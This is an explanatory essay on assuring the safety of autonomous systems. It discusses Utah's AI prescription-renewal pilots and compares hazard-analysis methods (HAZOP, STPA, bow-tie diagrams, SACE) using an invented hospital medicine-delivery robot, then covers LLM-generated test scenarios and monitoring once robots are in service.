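The pharmacist looks like the strongest remaining check. According to a comment quoted in Drug Topics (2026), a pharmacist can measure the blood pressure of someone renewing lisinopril, a common blood pressure drug, but Doctronic's software cannot. However, Doctronic's own proposal describes pharmacists as overburdened. Under the pilot, they may spend less time chasing doctors for authorisations, but the agreement does not require them to use the time saved to measure blood pressure.

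Patients know things that aren't in their records. In Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm*, Daniel Aaron, a University of Utah physician, gives the example of someone who comes in for a renewal and mentions a headache or a rash. The software asks about new symptoms too, perhaps more consistently than a busy doctor. But it depends on the patient's answers, and patients usually can't feel high blood pressure or early kidney disease.

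### The cost of missed medicines

Doctors' caution also harms patients. The memorandum cites an estimate that about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States are associated with patients not taking their medicines as prescribed. In Utah, a new patient may wait weeks or months for an appointment, while the software can renew a prescription in minutes. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* gives the price as $4.

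Faster renewals could prevent only some of those deaths. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting a prescription, a share that includes people who cannot afford the medicine. Others stop taking their medicine because of side effects or because they feel well. On its public page, the state says it does not yet have robust evidence of benefits because it plans to measure most of them in later phases. So far it mainly has anecdotes about round-the-clock access and help in several languages.

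The benefit probably depends on what the software replaces. A patient who would otherwise go six weeks without blood pressure tablets is likely to gain from even an imperfect renewal. But the renewal could harm a patient who might otherwise have seen a doctor who noticed that the tablets were no longer working. To tell these patients apart, the state would need to record whether each patient had a regular doctor and when they last saw one.

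### Liability for a wrong renewal

The agreement makes Doctronic responsible for monitoring its system and leaves injured patients free to sue. It also protects the doctor named as prescriber from state discipline if that doctor relied on the software and had no direct contact with the patient. Each renewal can therefore carry the name of a doctor who made no decision about it. The protection seems fair to the doctor, but a pharmacist can take less assurance from the name than before.

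Doctronic took out malpractice insurance that, according to Becker's Hospital Review, holds the software to the same standard as a physician. Yet in its terms of service, the company said it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped claims at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In its memorandum, the state called for removing the malpractice clause and exempting renewals from the cap. The slides for the medical board list changes to the terms intended to clarify liability. Michelle Mello, a Stanford law professor cited by TechTarget, still found the contract unclear about who would be responsible for injuries. She also warned that a company might change its software substantially after approval without facing the same scrutiny again.

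### The pilot in late 2026

The state has kept the pilot but dropped two drugs from the list, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026). The original agreement was for 12 months and could be extended once, by up to a year. Officials have set up a working group with the licensing board. The American College of Physicians has urged the board to oppose any move to autonomous renewals without independently validated evidence of safety.

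In October 2026, Utah approved more pilots, including one in which software from Nolla Health prescribes acne creams and gels to new patients. Nolla met with the licensing board before approval, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews, so the reviewer is more independent of the company than Doctronic's employees are. A mistake with an acne cream is also less likely to cause serious harm.

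Another company, August AI, will renew existing prescriptions much as Doctronic does. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) says August AI's software also checks each request against Surescripts. If a doctor has stopped a medicine but Surescripts still shows it as active, a patient who asks both companies could get the same wrong answer from each.

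## How to find the gaps before an accident

Two prescription programs that read the same pharmacy record can make the same mistake. Anyone who lists where each program gets its information can spot this before a patient takes the wrong medicine. Similar checks could have found some of the problems behind the Tempe crash and the 737 MAX crashes. Before removing the second person from its test cars, Uber could have listed what that person did, and Boeing could have tested its pilots with all the alarms sounding.

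A hospital or transport company could do most of this work with a spreadsheet and some patience:

1. List every mitigation, including habits that appear in no rulebook. The people who do the job now are the best source, and it helps to follow them for a shift.
2. Write down what a person does in each mitigation: notice, interpret, decide, act, check another's work or stop the operation.
3. Name what will do each of those jobs once the machine is running. "The system" is too vague. The answer should be a particular sensor, program or member of staff, and if nobody can name one, there is a gap.
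4. Ask whether the replacement shares data, power, a network or staff with the thing it protects against.
5. Test it when many machines need it at once, and in conditions outside the operating domain.
6. Choose what to count once the machine is in service, and agree what result would lead managers to withdraw it.

### A robot that carries medicines

In this invented example, a hospital buys twelve robots to carry medicines from its pharmacy to the wards, a job porters used to do on foot. Each robot senses its surroundings with lidar and cameras. A machine-learning program recognises people and objects, and fixed rules determine how the robot responds to them. A porter at a help desk can steer any robot over the hospital's wireless network.

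The first four steps might produce this table for three of the hospital's existing mitigations.

| Mitigation | What a porter did | What does the job now | What it shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire alarm | Heard it, stopped delivering and kept doorways clear | A network message triggers a rule to stop | Power and network cables that a fire may damage |
| Wet-floor sign | Read it and kept off the wet patch | Lidar detects an obstacle, but nothing detects the wet floor | The sensors that also have to detect people |
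| Clear path for the resuscitation team | Heard running feet and stood against the wall | The robot stops when it detects people, and the help desk can move it | The network, and a porter who may be busy with an evacuation |

A wet-floor sign is meant to keep traffic off the wet patch, but the software plans a path around the sign that takes the robot straight across the patch. A safety inspector who checks only the sign will find nothing wrong, because the sign is still in the right place.

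Porters also did useful things that aren't in any written mitigation, such as smelling smoke or finding a patient who had fallen in a corridor. The hospital can accept losing some of these, but it should do so knowingly.

For the fifth step, suppose a fire alarm stops all twelve robots and the porter needs two minutes to move each one. The porter finishes moving the last robot after 24 minutes, which is too late for a resuscitation team that needs to get past. A test with one robot would not have revealed this delay.

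The load can also come from outside. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, describe a group of robotaxis that stopped in the street because concertgoers nearby had overloaded the mobile phone network. The concert wasn't on that street, so a test of local traffic conditions would probably have missed the problem. A hospital could ask what else uses its wireless network, and when.

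### HAZOP and its guide words

People who know a system well tend to overlook the failures they consider unlikely. The chemical industry developed the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, in the early 1970s to make the search for failures more systematic. As *Identification of Potential Hazardous Events for an Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (2018) explains, people from several disciplines take an item, such as a valve, and combine one of its properties, such as flow, with a guide word, such as "too much". They then discuss what could cause that combination and what its consequences would be.

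The standard guide words work better for pipes than for cameras. *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities* (Molloy and McDermid, 2022) adapts them to errors in a machine's world model and adds "intermittent", for an object that the software detects, loses and detects again. Six of the paper's ten guide words give these results for the hospital robot.

| Guide word | Error in the robot's world model | Possible result |
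|---|---|---|
| No | A parked bed hides the wet-floor sign | The robot enters the wet patch at full speed and cannot brake properly |
| Other than | The software classifies the sign as an ordinary obstacle | The robot steers around the sign and over the wet floor |
| As well as | The software takes a laundry trolley for the resuscitation team | The robot pulls over needlessly and delivers late |
| Reverse | The team is approaching, but the software calculates that it is moving away | The robot sets off into its path |
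| Late | The software detects the team only after it has come round a corner | The robot stops right in front of it |
| Intermittent | The fire alarm message drops out and returns | The robot stops and starts among people who are leaving |

Molloy and McDermid illustrate both "late" and "intermittent" with the Tempe crash, in which Uber's software recognised the danger too late and kept reclassifying Elaine Herzberg.

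Many errors are harmless, so the team has to consider each one in its setting. Molloy and McDermid show a Tesla's display where a cloud appears as a lorry, an error that probably endangered nobody. Another Tesla mistook the moon for an amber traffic light, and a car that slowed in response might be hit from behind.

The number of combinations also grows quickly. Applying ten guide words to 20 items in five situations gives a team 1,000 cases to discuss. Using fewer guide words can save time. *Functional Safety Analysis for Infrastructure-Enabled Depot Autonomy System* (2026) used four (loss of function, more than intended, less than intended and intermittent) and identified eight hazards for automated vehicles in a depot. But *Hazard analysis of human-robot interactions with HAZOP-UML* (2016) warns that too few guide words can make the results as questionable as too many, and that success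 depends heavily on the analysts and how well they work together.

The York framework's three kinds of gap in a world model are a useful cross-check. The guide word "late" already covers timing errors, in which the model lags behind events. Framing errors, in which the model leaves out something a safe decision needs, are easier to miss because people apply guide words to the items on their list, and "wet floor" will not be on it if the robot's developers never thought of it. The hospital is more likely to find this gap by asking what porters used to look for.

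None of the ten guide words directly covers external inconsistency, in which the machine's model of the situation conflicts with somebody else's, so it needs a separate question. For example, the resuscitation team might expect the robot to move to the wall, as porters did, while the robot's software predicts that the team will go around it.

Molloy and McDermid left out the standard words "before" and "after", since the order in which objects enter the world model rarely matters. But order matters in a fire. If the fire doors close before the robot has left the doorway, the robot will hold one open.

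HAZOP also has a more fundamental limitation: it assumes that problems arise only when something deviates from the design's intent, as *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022) points out. A robot that receives the alarm and immediately stops in a doorway has done what its designers intended. A nurse taking part in the study might object to where it stopped, but none of HAZOP's guide words would prompt the objection.

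### STPA and unsafe commands

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is better suited to that problem. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed it from the idea that safety is a problem of control. Engineers first state the losses they want to prevent, such as a patient dying because help arrived late. They then draw a diagram of everyone and everything that controls the robot, showing the commands each can give and the information each receives. For every command, they consider four ways it could be unsafe, then look for causes.

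Here are the four ways for the command to stop.

| How the command can be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Missing when needed | The software does not stop the robot when the team comes out of a side door |
| Given when it causes danger | The software stops the robot in a narrow corridor that the team needs |
| Too early, too late or in the wrong order | The software stops the robot after it has entered a fire doorway instead of before |
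| Ended too soon or continued too long | The robot sets off again when the first doctor has passed but the trolley has not |

The HAZOP guide words did not prompt anyone to find the narrow corridor hazard. The sensors, network and brakes all work, but the machine stops, as designed, in a place where stopping is dangerous.

The diagram can also expose a missing command. A stationary robot affects the resuscitation team most, but the team has no way to make it move. The hospital could put a large button on each robot that releases its brakes so anyone can push it aside. The button would work without the network or the help desk.

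STPA can produce more material than a team can handle. The University of York's *Identifying hazardous system behaviour* describes a vehicle analysis that found over 1,000 causal factors for unsafe control actions. STPA also doesn't estimate how likely each factor is, so the hospital would still have to decide which to deal with first. Molloy and McDermid report that STPA has limitations where a person and a machine share control, although engineers can extend it to handle such cases.

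### What a bow-tie diagram adds

A bow-tie diagram helps the hospital see whether it has enough protection against a particular event. The event goes in the middle, with its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. Engineers draw a line from each cause to the event, through the barriers that should prevent it, and from the event to each consequence, through the barriers that should limit the harm.

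Take the event "a robot blocks the resuscitation team". From left to right, the diagram might contain:

| Cause | Barrier before the event | Barrier after the event | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot detects the team late | Routes avoid the corridors the team uses most | Help desk steers the robot away | Team arrives a few seconds late |
| Fire alarm stops the robot | Robot leaves the corridor before it stops | Staff push the robot aside | Team loses about a minute |
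| Robot loses the network | Robot drives to a parking bay without help | Team takes another corridor | Team arrives several minutes late |

Ward staff can understand a diagram like this without training and say which barriers do not exist in practice. The diagram is less useful for showing that two of its parts depend on the same thing. For example, the help desk needs the network, so it cannot help when a network failure caused the blockage.

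Suppose robots block the team ten times a year, twice because of network failures, and the help desk normally fails to clear the way 1 time in 10. Someone who multiplied the two figures would expect one serious delay a year (10 × 0.1). But the help desk cannot clear either of the two network blockages:

8 × 0.1 + 2 × 1 = 2.8 serious delays a year

The hospital can make this mistake less likely by labelling every barrier with the data, power, network and people it depends on. It can then look closely at any barrier with a label that also appears among the causes.

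In this example, HAZOP is most useful for finding errors in what the robot detects, STPA for unsafe responses when everything works, and the bow-tie for gaps in the protection against a known event. There is less evidence from real projects about which method finds the most problems. Molloy and McDermid recommend, from their own experience, STPA for a whole vehicle and guide words for its perception, because a camera and its software mainly process a flow of information. The York count of 1,000 causal factors doesn't show how many would ever have caused harm. A fairer comparison would give the same robot to several teams using different methods, then check their lists against what happened in service.

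### The eight stages of SACE

A list of hazards does not show that anyone has dealt with them. Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, set out a way to get from a machine's first design to a safety case. The University of York published SACE in 2022 and revised it in July 2026. It has eight stages, which engineers repeat as the design changes:

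1. Define the operating context. Developers describe what the machine does by itself and under what conditions. For an office delivery robot, Hawkins and colleagues recommend recording what the doors are made of, because lidar may not detect a translucent one.
2. Identify hazardous scenarios, by examining each decision the machine has to make.
3. Write a safe operating concept. This sets requirements for behaviour that people can observe, such as leaving room for a trolley to pass. It may also restrict the machine after a fault, for example to a low speed when its long-range sensors fail.
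4. Turn the concept into safety requirements for each part of the machine without losing the original intent.
5. Show that the design can meet those requirements.
6. Look for dangerous failures that the design could introduce, from a broken sensor to a misclassified person.
7. Make sure the machine remains safe outside its intended conditions.
8. Test the parts and the whole machine, and collect the evidence.

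In stage two, engineers compare the real situation with the machine's picture of it and work out what each possible decision would lead to. Hawkins and colleagues do this for a robot with an object in its path. If the robot has detected the object, continuing at the same speed leads to a collision, slowing down leads to a less severe one, and going around is safe. They mark "stop and wait" as a possible obstruction hazard rather than assuming it is safe. An obstruction that might only annoy someone in an office could lead to a death in the hospital.

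They also consider how the surroundings affect the severity of an injury. A wet floor can make the robot's wheels slip when it brakes, so it hits a person faster than its designers calculated. A collision that bruises an adult might break a small child's bones.

Three of SACE's companion methods give more detail on parts of this process. Two of them treat a wrong world model separately from a wrong decision. Safety Assurance of Understanding in Autonomous Systems (SAUS) uses Molloy and McDermid's guide words to find errors in the world model. Safety Assurance of Decision-Making in Autonomous Systems (SADA) is used to find decisions that would be unsafe even if the world model were perfect. The third, AMLAS, covers the data, training and testing of any machine-learning components.

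The hospital may need a better sensor if the robot fails to detect the resuscitation team, but if the robot detects the team and still stops in its way, somebody has to change the rule it follows. The sudden dose changes that the York team found in sepsis software were also a problem with decisions, because they could occur even when every measurement was correct. Osborne, Hawkins and McDermid argue in *Analysing the Safety of Decision-Making in Autonomous Systems* that machine decisions can create hazards that an equivalent system under human control would not have, for example because the machine lacks a person's understanding of the world. A human porter would know to keep out of a resuscitation team's way without being given a rule.

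SACE covers one machine at a time and does not explicitly deal with several working together, so people using it could miss the queue of twelve robots at the help desk. It also assumes that somebody has already defined "sufficiently safe". To show how hard that is, Hawkins and colleagues cite a consultation in which Britain's Law Commission asked whether a self-driving car should be as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who causes no accidents, or safer than the average driver. None of the three options won a majority.

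### Outside the intended conditions

Stage seven deserves the most attention when a machine replaces a person, because people often deal with unusual conditions without any plan. Koopman and Widen point out that traditional safety cases can leave the limits of operation to human judgement. A pilot, for instance, is supposed to avoid flying in extreme weather. Without a pilot, something else has to keep the machine within its limits, and the machine needs a safe response when conditions change too suddenly for it to stay within them.

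Hawkins and colleagues say developers should assess what could happen outside the operating domain, show that the machine can recognise the domain's boundary, make the transitions in and out safe, and choose a strategy that minimises risk. Developers must then demonstrate that the strategy works.

Recognising the boundary of an operating domain can be difficult. Suppose the hospital's robots are safe only on dry floors, and a pipe bursts. A robot that cannot detect water has no way to tell that it has left its operating domain. The hospital could fit a wheel-slip sensor, but that would react only once the robot was on the wet floor. A leak detector that messages the robots would warn them earlier, provided the leak hasn't damaged the network.

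The safest response also depends on where the robot is. In a wide corridor, it can move to the wall and stop. In a fire doorway, it should clear the door first, and in a lift, it should get out at the next safe floor. A single rule to stop immediately is easier to program and test, but it would leave some robots in doorways and lifts.

Even a robot parked in a good place may have an urgent antibiotic locked inside it, so nurses need a way to open it without the network, and the pharmacy needs to know which deliveries have not arrived. The return to service also needs planning, because if all twelve robots set off as soon as the alarm ends, they will meet staff bringing patients back to the wards.

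Regulators are likely to ask for evidence of this. In September 2024, representatives of six British regulatory and assurance bodies discussed what they would want to see before accepting an autonomous inspection robot. *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics and Autonomous Systems* (Abeywickrama, Wheeler and colleagues, 2025) reports that their answers included evidence about fallback as well as normal operation, tests showing that the AI and the safety system are independent, and guarantees that human operators can intervene when needed. The invented hospital would have to show that its porter can free a robot during a fire, not just say that it has a help desk.

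### Are better methods enough?

Safety engineers disagree about how much of their discipline needs to change. McDermid and colleagues hold that its basic principles still apply to autonomous machines. For example, engineers should still look for single points of failure and eliminate them or reduce their effects. But the established methods need additions, such as SACE, to deal with machine perception and decisions.

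Leveson goes further and argues that many traditional methods miss accidents in which every part works as specified but the parts interact dangerously. Engineers who use these methods describe an accident as a chain of failures, in which one broken part or human error leads to the next, and look for ways to break the chain. The Cruise crash in San Francisco and the robot in the narrow corridor both fit her argument quite well.

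The York researchers accept much of this. Molloy and McDermid concede that failure-focused methods do not explicitly examine whether the intended behaviour is safe. HAZOP can also find hazards that don't involve broken parts, because it looks for deviations, which can occur when everything works. The remaining disagreement is largely about which method to start with, and an organisation can use both.

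Koopman and Widen think the definition of safety is too narrow. In ISO 26262, harm means physical injury or damage to people, and a hazard is a potential source of harm caused by malfunctioning behaviour. If a robotaxi stops as its designers intended and holds up a fire engine, nothing has malfunctioned. The delay may contribute to a death, but it does not clearly fit the standard's definition of a hazard. ISO 21448 covers hazardous behaviour without a malfunction, but Koopman and Widen think it is still written mainly for crashes.

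San Francisco's fire department made 74 reports of robotaxis interfering with its work. Nobody definitively showed that any of these incidents hurt someone, which is partly why they fit badly into a system based on injuries. Eleven occurred in or around the Tenderloin, a small, disadvantaged district with an unusually large number of emergency calls.

Another objection is that car makers usually assess each hazard separately and consider the car safe if no single one poses an unreasonable risk. Koopman and Widen note that ISO 26262 does not explicitly require car makers to add up the risks. UL 4600 comes closer to what Koopman and Widen want, because it considers overall risk and counts damage to property and the environment as losses.

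Existing definitions of a hazard are arguably broad enough if engineers apply them well. Molloy and McDermid describe hazards as undesirable situations that pose a risk to life, which would include a blocked corridor during a resuscitation. SACE already lists obstruction as a possible hazard.

But a supplier under commercial pressure may do only what a standard requires. If the standard lets the supplier leave out delays to other people, the hospital may never see an analysis of them, however good the method. Koopman and Widen have the stronger case here. Their proposal is also less radical than it sounds, because they try to stay close to the existing definitions and say that current techniques for finding hazards still apply. The hospital can write "must not delay an emergency team" into its contract without waiting for the standards to change.

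### Letting language models invent the tests

Even a good analysis leaves the hospital with far more situations than it can test. Engineers often generate them at random in a simulator, which covers many situations but finds rare, difficult combinations only by chance. In *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios for Safety Assurance*, Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026) tried using language models, programs trained on large amounts of text, to invent harder tests.

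Researchers tested a simulated robot that had to visit numbered tiles around a circular room without hitting obstacles. One language model wrote test layouts from a description of the room, the robot and its requirements. Another criticised each layout so that the first could improve it. After each simulation, the first model wrote similar layouts if the robot had done badly and different ones if it had done well. Everything ran on a laptop, so a company could keep its safety data private.

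Hodge and colleagues compared 512 of these layouts with two sets of 512 random ones and ran each layout 50 times. The robot failed and collided more often in the layouts from the language models. It had particular trouble with dense clusters of obstacles near its starting point, a weakness that engineers could then correct. It also could not detect when it was boxed in, and either kept trying until time ran out or pushed aside an obstacle, which in a hospital corridor might be a drip stand.

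One pair of layouts shows why the choice of measurement matters. In the original, the robot hit obstacles 144 times in 50 runs. In the revised version, which had fewer obstacles near the start, collisions fell to 89, but the robot ran out of time in 15 runs instead of 2. Someone counting only collisions would call the revised layout easier, even though a stuck robot might be the greater danger for the resuscitation team.

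The experiment used one simulated room in which none of the obstacles moved, so it provides little evidence about running people. The language models favoured certain patterns and usually chose the maximum number of obstacles, which left much of the range untested. Some layouts exceeded the limit of ten obstacles, and some revisions accidentally made a hard test easy. Hodge and colleagues recommend using the method alongside random tests.

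A language model also works from the description it receives. When the researchers removed parts of the description, the layouts began to break the rules in those parts. If the hospital's description does not mention wet floors, its tests may well leave them out too, so the porters' knowledge has to be added to the description first.

### Warning signs in service

SACE covers only the work developers do before a machine enters service. Burton and McDermid argue that assurance has to continue afterwards, because some uncertainty will remain however careful the developers were. Injuries are a poor guide at this stage because they are rare, and several people may have been hurt by the time a pattern appears.

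The hospital can count more frequent events that suggest a mitigation is weakening.

| What to count | What it might reveal |
|---|---|
| Stops of over 30 seconds in a corridor | Robots are meeting situations their software cannot resolve |
| Times that staff push a robot out of the way | Staff have taken on a safety task that nobody assigned to them |
| The longest wait for the help desk each week | The desk may not cope in an emergency, even if the average wait is short |
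| Share of the robots' warnings that staff act on | Staff may be ignoring them, as many did with sepsis alerts |
| Robots that make the same mistake on the same day | One fault may affect the whole fleet |

Some of these signs are easy to misread. If staff stop pushing robots aside, the robots may have improved, or people may have learned to take a longer route, and somebody has to go and look to find out which.

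Each count also needs a total to compare it with. Ten blocked corridors in a month mean one thing if the robots made 200 trips and another if they made 20,000. For rare emergencies, the total is the number of times a robot and the resuscitation team actually met. Suppose they meet 60 times and the robot never causes a delay. If the true rate of delay were 5%, the hospital would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of seeing a record that good:

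0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046

Sixty successful meetings are reasonable evidence that the failure rate is below 5%, but not that it is below 1%. The hospital could learn faster by running drills in which staff rush a trolley towards a robot at different corners and times of day.

A measurement is useful only if somebody acts on it. Uber caught 18 operators breaking its phone rule but kept relying on one person per car. Before the first delivery, the hospital should decide how many blocked corridors it will accept and give a named person the power to stop the robots. That person should not also be responsible for delivering medicines on time.

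Whenever the supplier updates the robots' software, the hospital should repeat the drills and start a new count.
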